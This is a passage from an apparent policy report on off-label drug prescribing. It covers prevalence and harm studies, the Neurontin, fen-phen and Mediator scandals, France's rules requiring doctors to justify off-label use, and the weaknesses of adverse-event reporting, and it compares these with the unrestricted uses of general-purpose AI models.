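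Under the FDA's January 2025 guidance, companies may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines and textbook material about unapproved uses, along with their own presentations of these publications. The FDA recommends that they stick to scientifically sound studies and state prominently that it has not approved the use. They should also describe the serious risks, disclose which authors they paid and cite any sound study that reached the opposite conclusion. They should keep advertising for the approved uses separate, even within their booth at a medical conference. If a company does all this, the FDA will not treat the material on its own as evidence of a new intended use. When it published the guidance, the FDA marked it as not for implementation until the White House budget office had decided on the paperwork involved.

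### How common the practice is and how much harm it does

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) is the standard source for how often doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. It used a nationally representative 2001 survey of doctors to examine 160 commonly prescribed drugs, checking whether the FDA had approved each drug for the diagnosis and, if not, how strong the evidence was. About 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label. Of these, 73% had little or no scientific support (95% confidence interval, 61% to 84%). Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 15% of all the prescribing in the study was both off-label and poorly supported.

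These averages cover drugs that differ widely. The off-label share was 83% for gabapentin (Neurontin), which its maker had illegally promoted. Only 4% of off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong support, according to a summary by AHRQ, the federal health care research agency.

When a use is poorly supported, nobody has properly shown that the drug works for it, though it may. But doctors' reasonable guesses have sometimes been badly wrong. The FDA's guidance describes a widespread belief that treating minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would help patients survive. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, but in a controlled trial the patients who took them died at two and a half times the rate of the others. Kadiyala and colleagues give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which the FDA had approved for menopausal symptoms. Doctors began prescribing it to prevent heart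 disease as well, based on observational data, until a randomised trial showed that it made heart disease more common.

Later estimates of how often doctors prescribe off-label depend heavily on the definition. Blankart and Lichtenberg analysed 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. About 44% were off-label if the drug had to be approved for the condition linked to the prescription, but 25% were if approval for any of the patient's recorded conditions was enough. The broader test would treat trazodone as on-label for anyone with depression, including those who take it only to sleep. Blankart and Lichtenberg also cite an estimate by Bradford and colleagues, based on a survey of doctors' visits, that the off-label share rose from 29.9% in 1993 to 38.3% in 2008.

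In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues (2016) studied whether patients come to more harm when drugs are prescribed off-label. They followed 46,021 adults at primary care clinics in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. HMP Global Learning Network reported that 11.8% of these prescriptions were off-label, and that 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence.

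Patients taking drugs for approved uses had 12.5 adverse drug events per 10,000 months of treatment, compared with 19.7 for off-label uses. After adjusting for differences between the patients and drugs, Eguale and colleagues estimated that off-label use carried 1.44 times the risk of on-label use (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.60). Almost all of the excess came from off-label uses without strong evidence, which had a rate of 21.7 and an adjusted risk 1.54 times that of on-label use (1.37 to 1.72). For off-label uses with strong evidence, the ratio was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38). Eguale and colleagues describe this as the same risk as on-label use, which slightly overstates the result because the interval includes increases of up to 38%.

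The extra risk to one patient is small, since the difference between 21.7 and 12.5 comes to about one additional adverse event for every 90 years of treatment, but across millions of patients it would add up to a great many events. The study also cannot show that off-label prescribing caused the difference. Off-label patients are probably more vulnerable, as Dreischulte argues in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, and this may be why companies left them out of their trials. Still, vulnerability alone would not obviously explain why the excess appears mainly where the evidence is weak. Good evidence for a particular use seems to protect patients more than the FDA's approval of that use does.

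### What patients gain, and who pays for the evidence

A strict rule against off-label prescribing would leave some patients with almost no treatment. Companies have historically excluded children and pregnant women from trials, so drugs often have no approved use in these groups. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer therapies are off-label and that 62% of children's outpatient visits lead to an off-label prescription. The share varies widely with how ill the child is. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, found figures from 3.3% outside hospitals in Italy to 94% in an Irish intensive care unit for newborns. People with rare diseases are in a similar position because a company may never recover the cost of a trial for a few hundred patients.

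Economists who defend off-label prescribing emphasise speed. In *AI and the FDA*, on Marginal Revolution, Alex Tabarrok points out that doctors can act on a new finding as soon as they read it. When the RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone, an old, already approved drug, helped some COVID patients, doctors began prescribing it within hours. Tabarrok thinks a million people would probably have died if treatment had had to wait for new FDA trials. Blankart and Lichtenberg report that Bradford and colleagues found patterns of off-label prescribing consistent with doctors acting for their patients' benefit.

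The dexamethasone case strongly supports letting doctors act on good evidence before the FDA has reviewed it. It gives much weaker support to the typical off-label prescription, because the evidence for dexamethasone came from RECOVERY, a large randomised trial. Most off-label uses in the American and Canadian studies had no comparable evidence.

Evidence for an unapproved use may not emerge even after doctors start prescribing the drug for it. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* explains that a single doctor may see too few cases to tell a real effect from a placebo effect or from patients getting better on their own. Manufacturers could pay for a trial but have little reason to. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that Americans spent nearly $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019, while a trial for FDA approval typically costs about $19 million.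 If the trial failed, the makers would lose most of their sales. If it succeeded, other companies could start making the drug and share the gains, because it is out of patent.

China's Physician Law of 2021 comes closer to a duty to justify each use. It allows off-label prescribing when no effective or better treatment exists, but the doctor needs supporting evidence and the patient's consent, and hospitals must supervise the practice. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, the proportion of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% for inpatients and from 8.3% to 2.5% for outpatients between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2022. This is encouraging, but it is one department with no comparison group, and nobody reported whether the patients did better.

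### How far the comparison with AI goes

To the extent that off-label prescribing is tolerable, it is because it has several features that most uses of a general-purpose model lack. The hospital dosing assistant from the earlier examples can have nearly all of these features if the hospital makes the effort, but almost none are present when someone at home asks a chatbot about tablets.

| Feature | Off-label prescription | Hospital dosing assistant | Chatbot at home |
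|---|---|---|---|
| A trained person decides | Yes, a licensed prescriber | Yes, if staff really check the answers | No |
| The patient is known | Yes, usually with a medical history | Yes, if the system can read the records | Only what the user types |
| The product stays the same | Yes | Only if the hospital can fix the version | No |
| The possible uses form a finite list | Yes, the recognised medical conditions | Yes, if the hospital restricts it | No |
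| Someone keeps a record | Yes, but often without the reason | Yes, if the hospital sets one up | Perhaps the developer's logs, without the outcome |

Doctors' training matters even though they are unsure which uses the FDA has approved. A doctor can recognise an absurd dose and can lose their licence. Software can suggest an unapproved use without a doctor involved. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) reports a test of Claude 3 Sonnet, since superseded, as a shopping assistant. Lopez-Martinez gave the model photographs of drug labels and 14,300 questions built around known off-label uses of 35 drugs. An automated checker found off-label uses in 15.4% of the answers. He chose the questions to provoke such answers, so the figure does not show how often ordinary customers would have got them. The shopper had no doctor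 and the developer was not selling the drugs, so neither of the usual controls on off-label use applied as it normally would.

A doctor also makes the decision for one known patient at a time and often sees that patient again. If the drug makes things worse, the doctor has a fair chance of hearing about it and can try something else. An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants makes one decision for thousands of people and is unlikely to hear from those it wrongly rejects. Doctors do not usually profit from the particular drug they choose, whereas the employer saves money on recruitment and any mistakes harm the applicants.

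Because an approved drug stays the same, evidence about it can build up over decades. The trazodone that a patient takes today is the same molecule that the FDA approved in 1981, and a manufacturer that wants to change an approved drug may have to go back to the agency. AI developers replace their models far more often, and deployers change the instructions and tools around them. By the time a hospital finished a two-year trial of its dosing assistant, the product it tested might no longer be on sale.

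A use can be called "off-label" because a drug has a finite list of approved uses. Blankart and Lichtenberg could sort 1.6 million prescriptions because they had 348 drugs, 474 conditions and a database of which drug was approved for which condition. A general-purpose model has no such list. Its developer may publish a list of forbidden uses, but this is the reverse of a drug label, since it leaves every other use open without anyone having shown that the model does it well. Intended use is hard to establish for the same reason. If a company advertises an assistant for almost any task, a court could find that the company intends every use or none in particular, depending on how strictly it reads the advertisement.

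A pharmacy's records identify the patient, the drug and the dose, but often not the reason for the prescription. Eguale and colleagues could do their study only because doctors in the Quebec clinics used software to record the reason for each treatment and its outcome. When someone asks a chatbot about a drug, the reason is often plain from the conversation, which the developer may have kept, but the developer will rarely learn who took the drug or what happened to them.

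## Neurontin, fen-phen and Mediator: unapproved uses that went wrong

The Neurontin, fen-phen and Mediator cases help explain how a bad use spreads and why doctors keep prescribing a drug that does not work or is injuring people. Studies of off-label prescribing give averages, which reveal little about either question. In these three cases, lawsuits and official inquiries uncovered company papers and medical records that would normally have stayed private.

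### Neurontin

In December 1993 the FDA approved Neurontin, a brand of gabapentin, for adults with epilepsy to take alongside another drug. The account that follows comes mainly from Chief Judge Lynch's appeal court opinion in *In re Neurontin* (2013). The maker, Parke-Davis, expected $500 million in profits over the life of the patent. In 1995 it began planning to market the drug for conditions the FDA had not approved. By 2003 annual sales exceeded $2 billion, and Pfizer, which by then owned the drug, estimated that only about 10% of prescriptions were for approved uses. More than a third were for nerve pain, migraine or headache, and bipolar disorder. The court record includes figures for prescriptions and sales but not for the number of patients.

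The Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004) describes how Parke-Davis's parent company promoted these uses. The company paid doctors to attend dinners and trips, including one to the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. It also paid some doctors to let a sales representative sit in on patient visits and suggest treatments. When a speaker at a supposedly independent lecture planned to criticise the drug, the company planted people in the audience to ask favourable questions. It promoted Neurontin for bipolar disorder even though a study had found a placebo worked as well or better.

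Warner-Lambert could have asked the FDA to approve the new uses, but it decided that approval would hurt its business. Neurontin's patent was due to expire, and the company was developing a successor. If the FDA had approved Neurontin for a new use such as pain, cheap generic copies could have competed with the successor for those patients.

The company ran trials of the unapproved uses, but doctors got a distorted account of them. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 21 such trials, in which researchers compared internal documents, made public through litigation, with 12 published reports. In eight of the reports, the primary outcome (the measure researchers choose in advance to judge whether a drug works) differed from the one in the original plan. If researchers can choose it afterwards, a useless drug will often seem to work, because a trial that measures 20 unrelated outcomes will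 on average find one "significant" result by luck at the usual 5% threshold. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, a study of the company's internal documents, points out that no regulation required firms to publish all their findings, so a company could publish only the favourable ones.

Doctors were supposed to be the check on unapproved uses, and those at Kaiser, a large non-profit American health insurer, had unusually good support. Its drug information service summarised the evidence on each drug, including unpublished material from manufacturers, and committees used the summaries to decide which drugs its doctors should prescribe, and for whom. In Southern California the committee at first let only neurologists prescribe Neurontin, but it removed the last restrictions in September 1999. The trial court found that Kaiser had relied on the manufacturer's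 misrepresentations and omissions when it wrote the summaries. Few hospitals or clinics would check a product as carefully as Kaiser did, but Kaiser was still misled because the manufacturer controlled much of the evidence.

It is harder to say how many prescriptions the marketing caused. No doctor testified that they had prescribed Neurontin because of it. Meredith Rosenthal, a health economist who testified for Kaiser, argued that doctors are unreliable witnesses about what influences them, so she compared national spending on promotion with prescriptions. She attributed 99.4% of prescriptions for bipolar disorder to the fraud, 70% of those for nerve pain and 27.9% of those for migraine. Pfizer's expert changed some of her assumptions and found no significant relationship, but the court accepted her figures. The 99.4% figure seems suspiciously precise. Kaiser's own experience is simpler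 evidence that information affected prescribing. After Kaiser campaigned to limit the drug, the number of its patients starting it fell by about a third, while use kept rising nationally.

The case came to light because David Franklin, who worked at Parke-Davis for about five months in 1996, filed a whistleblower suit that August. Almost eight years later, in May 2004, Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to illegal promotion and agreed to pay $430 million in fines and settlements. That was less than three months of Neurontin sales at the 2003 rate. In 2010 a jury awarded Kaiser $47 million, which the court tripled to $142 million under racketeering law. An appeals court upheld the award in 2013.

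The trial court found no reliable evidence that Neurontin worked for bipolar disorder, for migraine or at high doses, but it found evidence that the drug helped with some kinds of nerve pain. Some patients had depressive side effects. For many others, the harm was probably that they missed the chance to take a better drug.

### Fen-phen

Fen-phen combined two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each for use alone and for only a few weeks. It never approved the combination, but doctors prescribed it for months or years. LSU Law's *The Fen-Phen Settlement* reports that sales of fenfluramine were fairly flat until 1992, when the combination became popular. In 1996 the FDA approved dexfenfluramine, a close chemical relative of fenfluramine, for longer use in very obese people.

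The CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997) estimated from about 14 million prescriptions that between 1.2 and 4.7 million people had taken the drugs. The range is wide because the agency did not know how long a typical patient had taken them. Bartle, the federal judge who later supervised the lawsuits, put the number at about six million.

*Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) describes how doctors discovered the harm, largely by chance. In May 1996 a surgeon at the Mayo Clinic repaired a leaking heart valve in a 41-year-old woman and noticed that it was glistening white. Valves looked like that in patients who had taken ergotamine, a migraine drug, but she had never taken it. Two months later another doctor learned that she had taken fen-phen for 25 months. In January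 1997 a doctor in Fargo, North Dakota, contacted the clinic to ask whether diet drugs could damage heart valves. The technicians who did his heart scans had found 12 patients with strange-looking valves, and all 12 had taken fen-phen.

By the summer the two centres had 24 cases, all women. Five had needed heart surgery. None of the doctors who examined their hearts had prescribed the diet drugs, so the prescribers did not see the result.

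The FDA acted quickly after the cases became public on 8 July 1997. It wrote to 700,000 doctors and institutions asking for similar cases, and by the end of September it had 144 reports. It also obtained heart scans of 284 patients from five clinics. About 33% had valve disease that met the FDA's definition, compared with an expected 5% or less in the general population. These surveys had no control group, and some clinics had not chosen their patients at random, but the difference was large enough for the FDA to ask the makers to withdraw fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine. They did so on 15 September, ten weeks after the announcement and 16 months after the operation at the Mayo Clinic.

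The damage can't be blamed entirely on the unapproved combination. Of the 113 reported cases that met the definition, 18 involved fenfluramine or dexfenfluramine without phentermine, and none involved phentermine alone. The FDA had approved dexfenfluramine for long-term use, although it had noted that trials had not established the drug's safety beyond a year. If doctors had kept to the approved uses, far fewer people would have been exposed, and for less time, but the drugs would still not have been safe. The valve damage might also have been discovered later, because doctors in Fargo would have seen fewer patients with abnormal valves.

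About 18,000 people sued. The maker, American Home Products (later Wyeth), agreed in 1999 to a national settlement under which it would pay up to $3.75 billion. *In re Diet Drugs* (Fuentes, 2004), an appeal court opinion, describes a surge of claims, a large share of them from a few law firms that had organised mass heart screenings. The trial judge found that cardiologists working for these firms had made "unreasonable judgments on a broad scale", and ordered an audit of every claim. The Pink Sheet's *Wyeth diet drug litigation* later put the company's total charges at $21.1 billion. A bill of that size should make other drug companies careful, but the lawsuits were a poor way of finding out who had been injured, because some valve leakage is common in people who never took the drugs.

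### Mediator

Mediator, the brand name of benfluorex, stayed on sale in France for 33 years. The health ministry authorised it in 1974, and the French company Servier began selling it in 1976. It was meant for use alongside a diet by patients with high levels of certain blood fats and by overweight patients with diabetes, but doctors also prescribed it widely as an appetite suppressant. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that millions of people in France took it.

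*Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), the official inquiry by three members of the government's social affairs inspectorate, found that the drug had been an appetite suppressant all along. The body turns benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which is also the active product of fenfluramine, the drug in fen-phen. At the recommended doses, Mediator and the two fenfluramines produced about the same concentration of norfenfluramine in the blood, roughly 50 nanograms per millilitre. A patient with diabetes who took Mediator as the label said was therefore getting an effective dose of a diet drug. The name benfluorex even has the ending "-orex", which the World Health Organization uses for appetite suppressants, and Servier had tried and failed to have it changed.

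The French authorities had their best chance to act in 1995, after a large international study linked appetite suppressants to pulmonary hypertension, a rare and deadly disease of the arteries in the lungs. The medicines agency sharply restricted the fenfluramines but left Mediator alone, because it did not class the drug as an appetite suppressant. That same year, the health ministry banned pharmacists from using benfluorex, Mediator's active ingredient, in medicines they prepared themselves, because it was an appetite suppressant. The inquiry found that nobody in the agency's evaluation department had noticed the contradiction.

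According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the Italian medicines agency told its European counterpart of its doubts about Mediator in 1998, Spain reported a case in 2003, and the inspectors thought that France should have withdrawn the drug in 1999. A French doctor gave another warning in 2007. The French agency took Mediator off the market in late 2009, about 14 years after it had opened an informal safety investigation into the drug.

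IGAS (2011), a second report by the inspectorate, estimated from the available studies that Mediator caused 500 to 2,000 deaths, while Medical Xpress reported up to 1,800. These are statistical estimates rather than counts of identified victims. Experts often cannot attribute a patient's illness to the drug, even with individual medical files. Servier (2026) counted 10,241 compensation claims to the national scheme and 1,183 in the civil courts by the end of July 2026. Courts or their experts had examined 993 of the civil claims and attributed 263 to Mediator.

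In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter and injury, but not of fraud. It also fined the medicines agency €303,000. In December 2023 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) found that Servier had knowingly hidden the drug's appetite-suppressing properties from the start and had obtained its authorisation and renewals by fraud. It also held that the company should have warned of pulmonary hypertension from 1995 and of valve disease from 1997 at the latest. The court fined six Servier companies a total of €9.2 million and ordered them to repay €415.6 million to health insurers. It sentenced Jean-Philippe Seta, the group's former operational head, to four years, with three suspended and the rest to be served at home under electronic monitoring. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported that Servier would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest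 court for such cases.

### Four causes with different remedies

Nobody had to test these uses before they spread. For fen-phen, Connolly and colleagues cited a 1984 trial of how well the combination worked, but they knew of no study of its effects in animals. Requiring a trial might have helped there, if the trial had lasted long enough and included heart scans. It would not have been enough for Neurontin, because the company ran trials and misreported them. Whoever must justify a use therefore also needs a right to see the unfavourable results. A hospital relying on an AI developer's tests of its own model would need the same right.

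The sellers profited from uses they had not justified. The clearest case was Neurontin, whose maker had a financial reason not to seek approval. Fenfluramine's maker gained from fen-phen, a combination it had never asked the FDA to approve. Limits on promotion, such as those in American law, are meant to prevent this, but they do little when a use spreads by word of mouth or when the company hides what its drug is. The Paris appeal court found that Servier had used deception to get Mediator listed as a metabolic drug and reimbursed on the terms for that category. As a result, French health insurers spent hundreds of millions of euros on it without knowing what kind of drug it was.

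In most patients, the harm also looked like ordinary illness. An overweight, middle-aged person who is short of breath may have heart trouble with or without a diet drug, and nerve pain that persists on Neurontin looks like nerve pain that is hard to treat. Only 17% of the fen-phen patients who met the definition in the five surveys had an audible heart murmur, so a stethoscope exam would have missed most of them. The fen-phen harm was discovered because surgeons saw valves that looked very odd, but Neurontin's failures had no such sign. Many errors by AI systems also lack one. A qualified applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects looks like any other rejected applicant. Such harm is likely to show up only in a comparison with similar people who did not take the drug or were not screened by the tool.

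Regulators made matters worse by reviewing each drug for the use on its label. The FDA reviewed phentermine and fenfluramine separately, each for a few weeks' treatment of obesity, while patients were taking both for a year. French officials went by Mediator's official category and overlooked what it did in the body. Preventing the Mediator disaster would have required attention to the drug itself as well as its uses, because it exposed patients with diabetes to norfenfluramine even when doctors prescribed it as approved.

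### France's duty to justify each use

The French parliament responded in December 2011 with a law that kept off-label prescribing legal but required doctors to justify it. A doctor could prescribe a drug for an unapproved use only if no suitable approved alternative existed and either the medicines agency had issued a temporary recommendation for that use or the doctor judged the drug indispensable for the patient based on established science. The doctor also had to tell the patient that the use was unapproved, explain the risks and expected benefits, mark the prescription as off-label, and record the reasons in the patient's file.

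This covers much of what a justification should contain, including the purpose, the evidence, the alternatives and the person affected. But nobody has to read the reasons in the file unless something goes wrong. The duty also depends on doctors knowing which uses are unapproved, and American doctors in the survey described earlier did little better than guess. Doctors may also be tempted not to mark a prescription as off-label, because French health insurance does not normally pay for off-label prescriptions and the patient may be left with the bill.

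Temporary recommendations for use, known by their French initials as RTUs, made the agency rather than the doctor mainly responsible for justifying an unapproved use. The agency could act without an application from the company, either on its own initiative or at a minister's request, and bodies such as the national cancer institute, rare-disease centres and patient associations could alert it to a use. It then asked the manufacturer for its data and assessed whether the benefits probably outweighed the risks, a lower standard than full approval, which normally requires large trials. A recommendation lasted up to three years, and the agency could renew it. Each came with a protocol for monitoring patients, and the manufacturer had to organise the collection of data on benefits, side effects and how doctors were using the drug. Health insurance could then pay for the drug for that use.

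One recommendation worked much as intended. From January 2016 it allowed doctors to prescribe Truvada, an HIV treatment, to people at high risk of catching the virus, and it ended in 2017 once the drug had full approval for prevention. Randomised trials had already shown that Truvada prevents infection.

The monitoring was less successful with baclofen, a muscle relaxant that many French doctors were already prescribing for alcohol dependence when the agency issued a recommendation in 2014. Doctors were supposed to register their patients on a website, but registered only a small minority. The important safety evidence came from a separate 2017 study of health insurance records, which found more hospital stays and deaths among patients taking baclofen than among those on approved drugs for alcohol dependence, especially at high doses. The patients on baclofen may already have been more severely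 ill, but the agency cut the maximum dose to 80 milligrams a day. The study was possible because France's insurance system keeps records on almost the whole population, whether or not doctors fill in extra forms.

The most controversial recommendation was for Avastin, a cancer drug that eye specialists inject in tiny amounts to treat wet macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Lucentis, already approved for the disease, cost many times more. Parliament changed the law in 2012 so that the agency could recommend an unapproved use partly to save money, and reworded the rule in 2014 after drug companies objected. The Avastin recommendation took effect in September 2015. Critics argued that a scheme created to protect patients after Mediator had become a way to cut costs, and that it weakened the incentive to seek approval. These concerns are fair for the scheme as a whole,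 but the case for Avastin was stronger than for most unapproved uses because large trials had compared it directly with Lucentis and found similar effects on sight. Avastin's maker, Roche, had little reason to seek approval because its own subsidiary had developed Lucentis.

In July 2021 a scheme called compassionate access replaced the recommendations. For drugs already on the market, the agency now issues a "compassionate prescription framework", again for up to three years at a time. It does so when no appropriate treatment exists and the available data suggest the drug is effective and safe enough. For drugs with no French approval, a hospital doctor can apply on behalf of a named patient. A separate early-access scheme covers drugs whose makers intend to seek approval.

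The agency issued only a few dozen temporary recommendations in the decade or so the scheme lasted, but doctors prescribe hundreds of drugs for unapproved uses. For most of those uses, the only justification is still the one the doctor writes in the patient's file.

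## How adverse-event reporting works and what it misses

Regulators rarely see the reasons a doctor writes in a patient's file. For most unapproved uses, they depend on hearing about harm afterwards, mainly through adverse-event reports. Such a report describes harm that followed the use of a product, and the sender does not have to prove that the product caused it. If this system works well, a government can let people use products in untested ways and step in when something goes wrong. Premise 5, that people will notice the harm in time, depends on a system like this.

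### The path of a report

Suppose a woman's liver fails two months after she starts a new drug. She or her doctor may report this to the FDA, but US law doesn't require either of them to. They can instead tell the manufacturer, which must forward the report to the FDA, as CU Anschutz's *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* explains. The manufacturer has 15 days to do so if the injury is serious and the drug's label doesn't mention it.

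Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient surgery centres must by law report harm from medical devices, but doctors' offices don't have to. GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), a report by the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress, sets out the deadlines. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer alone. The manufacturer then has 30 days to tell the FDA.

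The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement that publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the launch did not change companies' reporting duties. The new system makes reports easier for researchers to search, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to submit them.

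### How a signal is found

A signal is a possible link between a product and an injury that deserves investigation. With millions of reports to search, regulators use statistics to decide where to look first. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed one simple method on the British database of drug reactions. It starts by sorting reports into four groups:

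| | Reports that name the injury | Reports that name something else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the injury's share of the reports on this drug with its share of the reports on all other drugs:

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d))

Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports on the drug, 20 of which mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports on other drugs, 200 of which mention it. Then a = 20, b = 980, c = 200 and d = 99,800. Liver failure appears in 2% of the reports on this drug and 0.2% of the rest, so the ratio is 10. At the rate for other drugs, about two of this drug's 1,000 reports would mention liver failure, instead of 20.

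Evans and his co-authors counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared value was at least 4, which suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. The example passes easily, with a chi-squared value of about 148. When they tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs, they got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 80, needed more work. The known reactions are some evidence that the method works, but people had to review all 481 signals to find the ones that needed more work.

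The FDA uses similar methods, which compare the number of reports linking a product to an injury with the number expected. It also publishes a quarterly list of potential signals of serious risks.

### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The denominator of each fraction is a number of reports, and nobody knows how many people took the drug without anyone sending a report. A ratio of 10 therefore does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely.

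Suppose that people report one case of liver failure in 20, so the 20 reports stand for 400 cases. If 40,000 people took the drug, one in 100 was injured. If 4 million took it, one in 10,000 was. The ratio is 10 either way, but many doctors would stop prescribing the drug in the first case and keep prescribing it in the second.

The ratio can also change while the drug remains just as dangerous. If a television programme about the same drug prompted 9,000 people to report nausea, the 20 reports of liver failure would make up 0.2% of 10,000 reports. The ratio would fall to 1, and the signal would disappear.

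The FDA warns that the reports in its adverse-event database contain duplicates, are unverified and cannot show how often an injury occurs. Many also lack basic facts. In *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, a 2026 study of FDA reports on these drugs, 42% of the reports lacked the patient's age. The researchers flagged 31 reactions, but only 21 passed the same tests when incomplete reports were left out.

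### How many injuries go unreported

Researchers can measure how much a reporting system misses by searching intensively for drug reactions in a hospital or a group of clinics, then checking how many reached the official database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 such studies. In the median study, 94% of the reactions never reached the database. Serious reactions also went mostly unreported. The median was 95% in the hospital studies that counted them separately, and 85% in studies of particular drugs already linked to particular serious reactions.

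Later estimates of the share of reactions reported vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of Canada's 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. Staff at one Australian hospital had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. Regulators therefore cannot correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown.

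It also notes that reports in the European Union's database have increased, but that the increase seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions. These reports may be useful, but they do little to fill the gap in reports of serious harm.

Underreporting is partly explained by what doctors know and believe about reporting, according to a 2009 review that García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) set out to update in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many signals begin when a clinician decides that an event might be important enough to report. A clinician who does not attribute an injury to the product will not report it, even if the law requires it.

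### Power morcellators

A power morcellator is a spinning blade inside a tube. Surgeons use it to cut up tissue so they can remove it through a small incision, and many used it to treat fibroids, which are benign growths in the uterus. But a few women who seem to have fibroids actually have a uterine sarcoma, a cancer that is hard to identify before surgery. In these women, the blade can scatter the cancer through the abdomen and greatly reduce their chance of surviving.

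The GAO report describes how the FDA cleared 25 morcellators between 1991 and 2014. For devices in this class, a manufacturer generally has to show only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The first morcellator qualified through its similarity to an instrument for operating on joints, which was itself derived from a battery-powered tool for cutting the skull. Nine of the 25 were cleared for general surgery and 14 specifically for gynaecological operations, so most of this use was not off-label. The FDA had reviewed the devices, in many cases for this purpose, but still relied on later reports to learn how dangerous they were.

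FDA officials had known since 1991 that morcellators could spread tissue. The labels of 12 devices advised surgeons to use a bag when cutting tissue that they knew or suspected was cancerous. But the officials thought hidden sarcomas were rare, because published estimates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 women with apparent fibroids. GAO found 30 articles published between 1980 and 2012 that mentioned the scattering of tissue or the need to remove every fragment. One of these, a 2012 study of 1,091 operations at a single hospital, found hidden cancer at nine times the rate doctors were quoting to patients. Even so, the FDA received no adverse-event report of a morcellator spreading cancer until December 2013, the same month newspapers began covering one patient's case.

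The FDA then acted fairly quickly. In April 2014 it reviewed the existing studies, estimated that one in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had a hidden sarcoma, and discouraged surgeons from using morcellators in these operations. In November it warned against using them on most women with fibroids. One professional society put the risk at between one in 1,500 and one in 2,000, and two societies worried that more women would have open surgery, which has its own dangers. Later evidence mostly supported the FDA. Fierce Biotech's *Flaws in adverse event reporting kept power morcellators in use* describes a Columbia University study of more than 36,000 women treated with morcellators at 500 hospitals, one in 370 of whom had a hidden uterine cancer. Another study found that surgeons largely stopped using morcellators in hysterectomies after the warning, and that complications from open surgery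 did not increase.

Hospitals had a legal duty to report serious injuries throughout this period. Two hospitals and a group of doctors told GAO that, before the FDA's warning, doctors would probably not have thought to report the spread of a cancer, because the morcellator had cut up tissue as it was supposed to. When the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after this and another device scandal, it found that some had not sent in required reports of deaths and injuries, and that staff often did not know all the rules. The FDA believed many other hospitals had the same problems. Marcia Crosse, who directed GAO's health care team, pointed out in The Cancer Letter's *Marcia Crosse* that large medical centres have people whose job includes this reporting.

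By September 2016 the FDA had 285 reports of cancer spread by morcellators. Manufacturers had sent more than 88% of them, and hospitals less than 2%, or at most five reports. Only five of the 285 concerned events after the November 2014 warning. FDA officials told GAO that publicity and lawsuits can bring in reports of old injuries. Publicity seems to have produced most of these reports, although the system is supposed to use reports to bring problems to light.

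### Device reports that the public could not see

Even when manufacturers did report, doctors could not always find the reports. Douglas Kwazneski was helping remove a patient's appendix when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched the FDA's public database for similar failures and found nothing. But more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

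KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* explains why his search failed. The FDA had let makers of certain devices send it spreadsheets of injuries and malfunctions instead of filing individual public reports. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. Under a separate exemption, a maker of pelvic mesh could file one public report of an injury and attach a spreadsheet with as many as 1,175 others.

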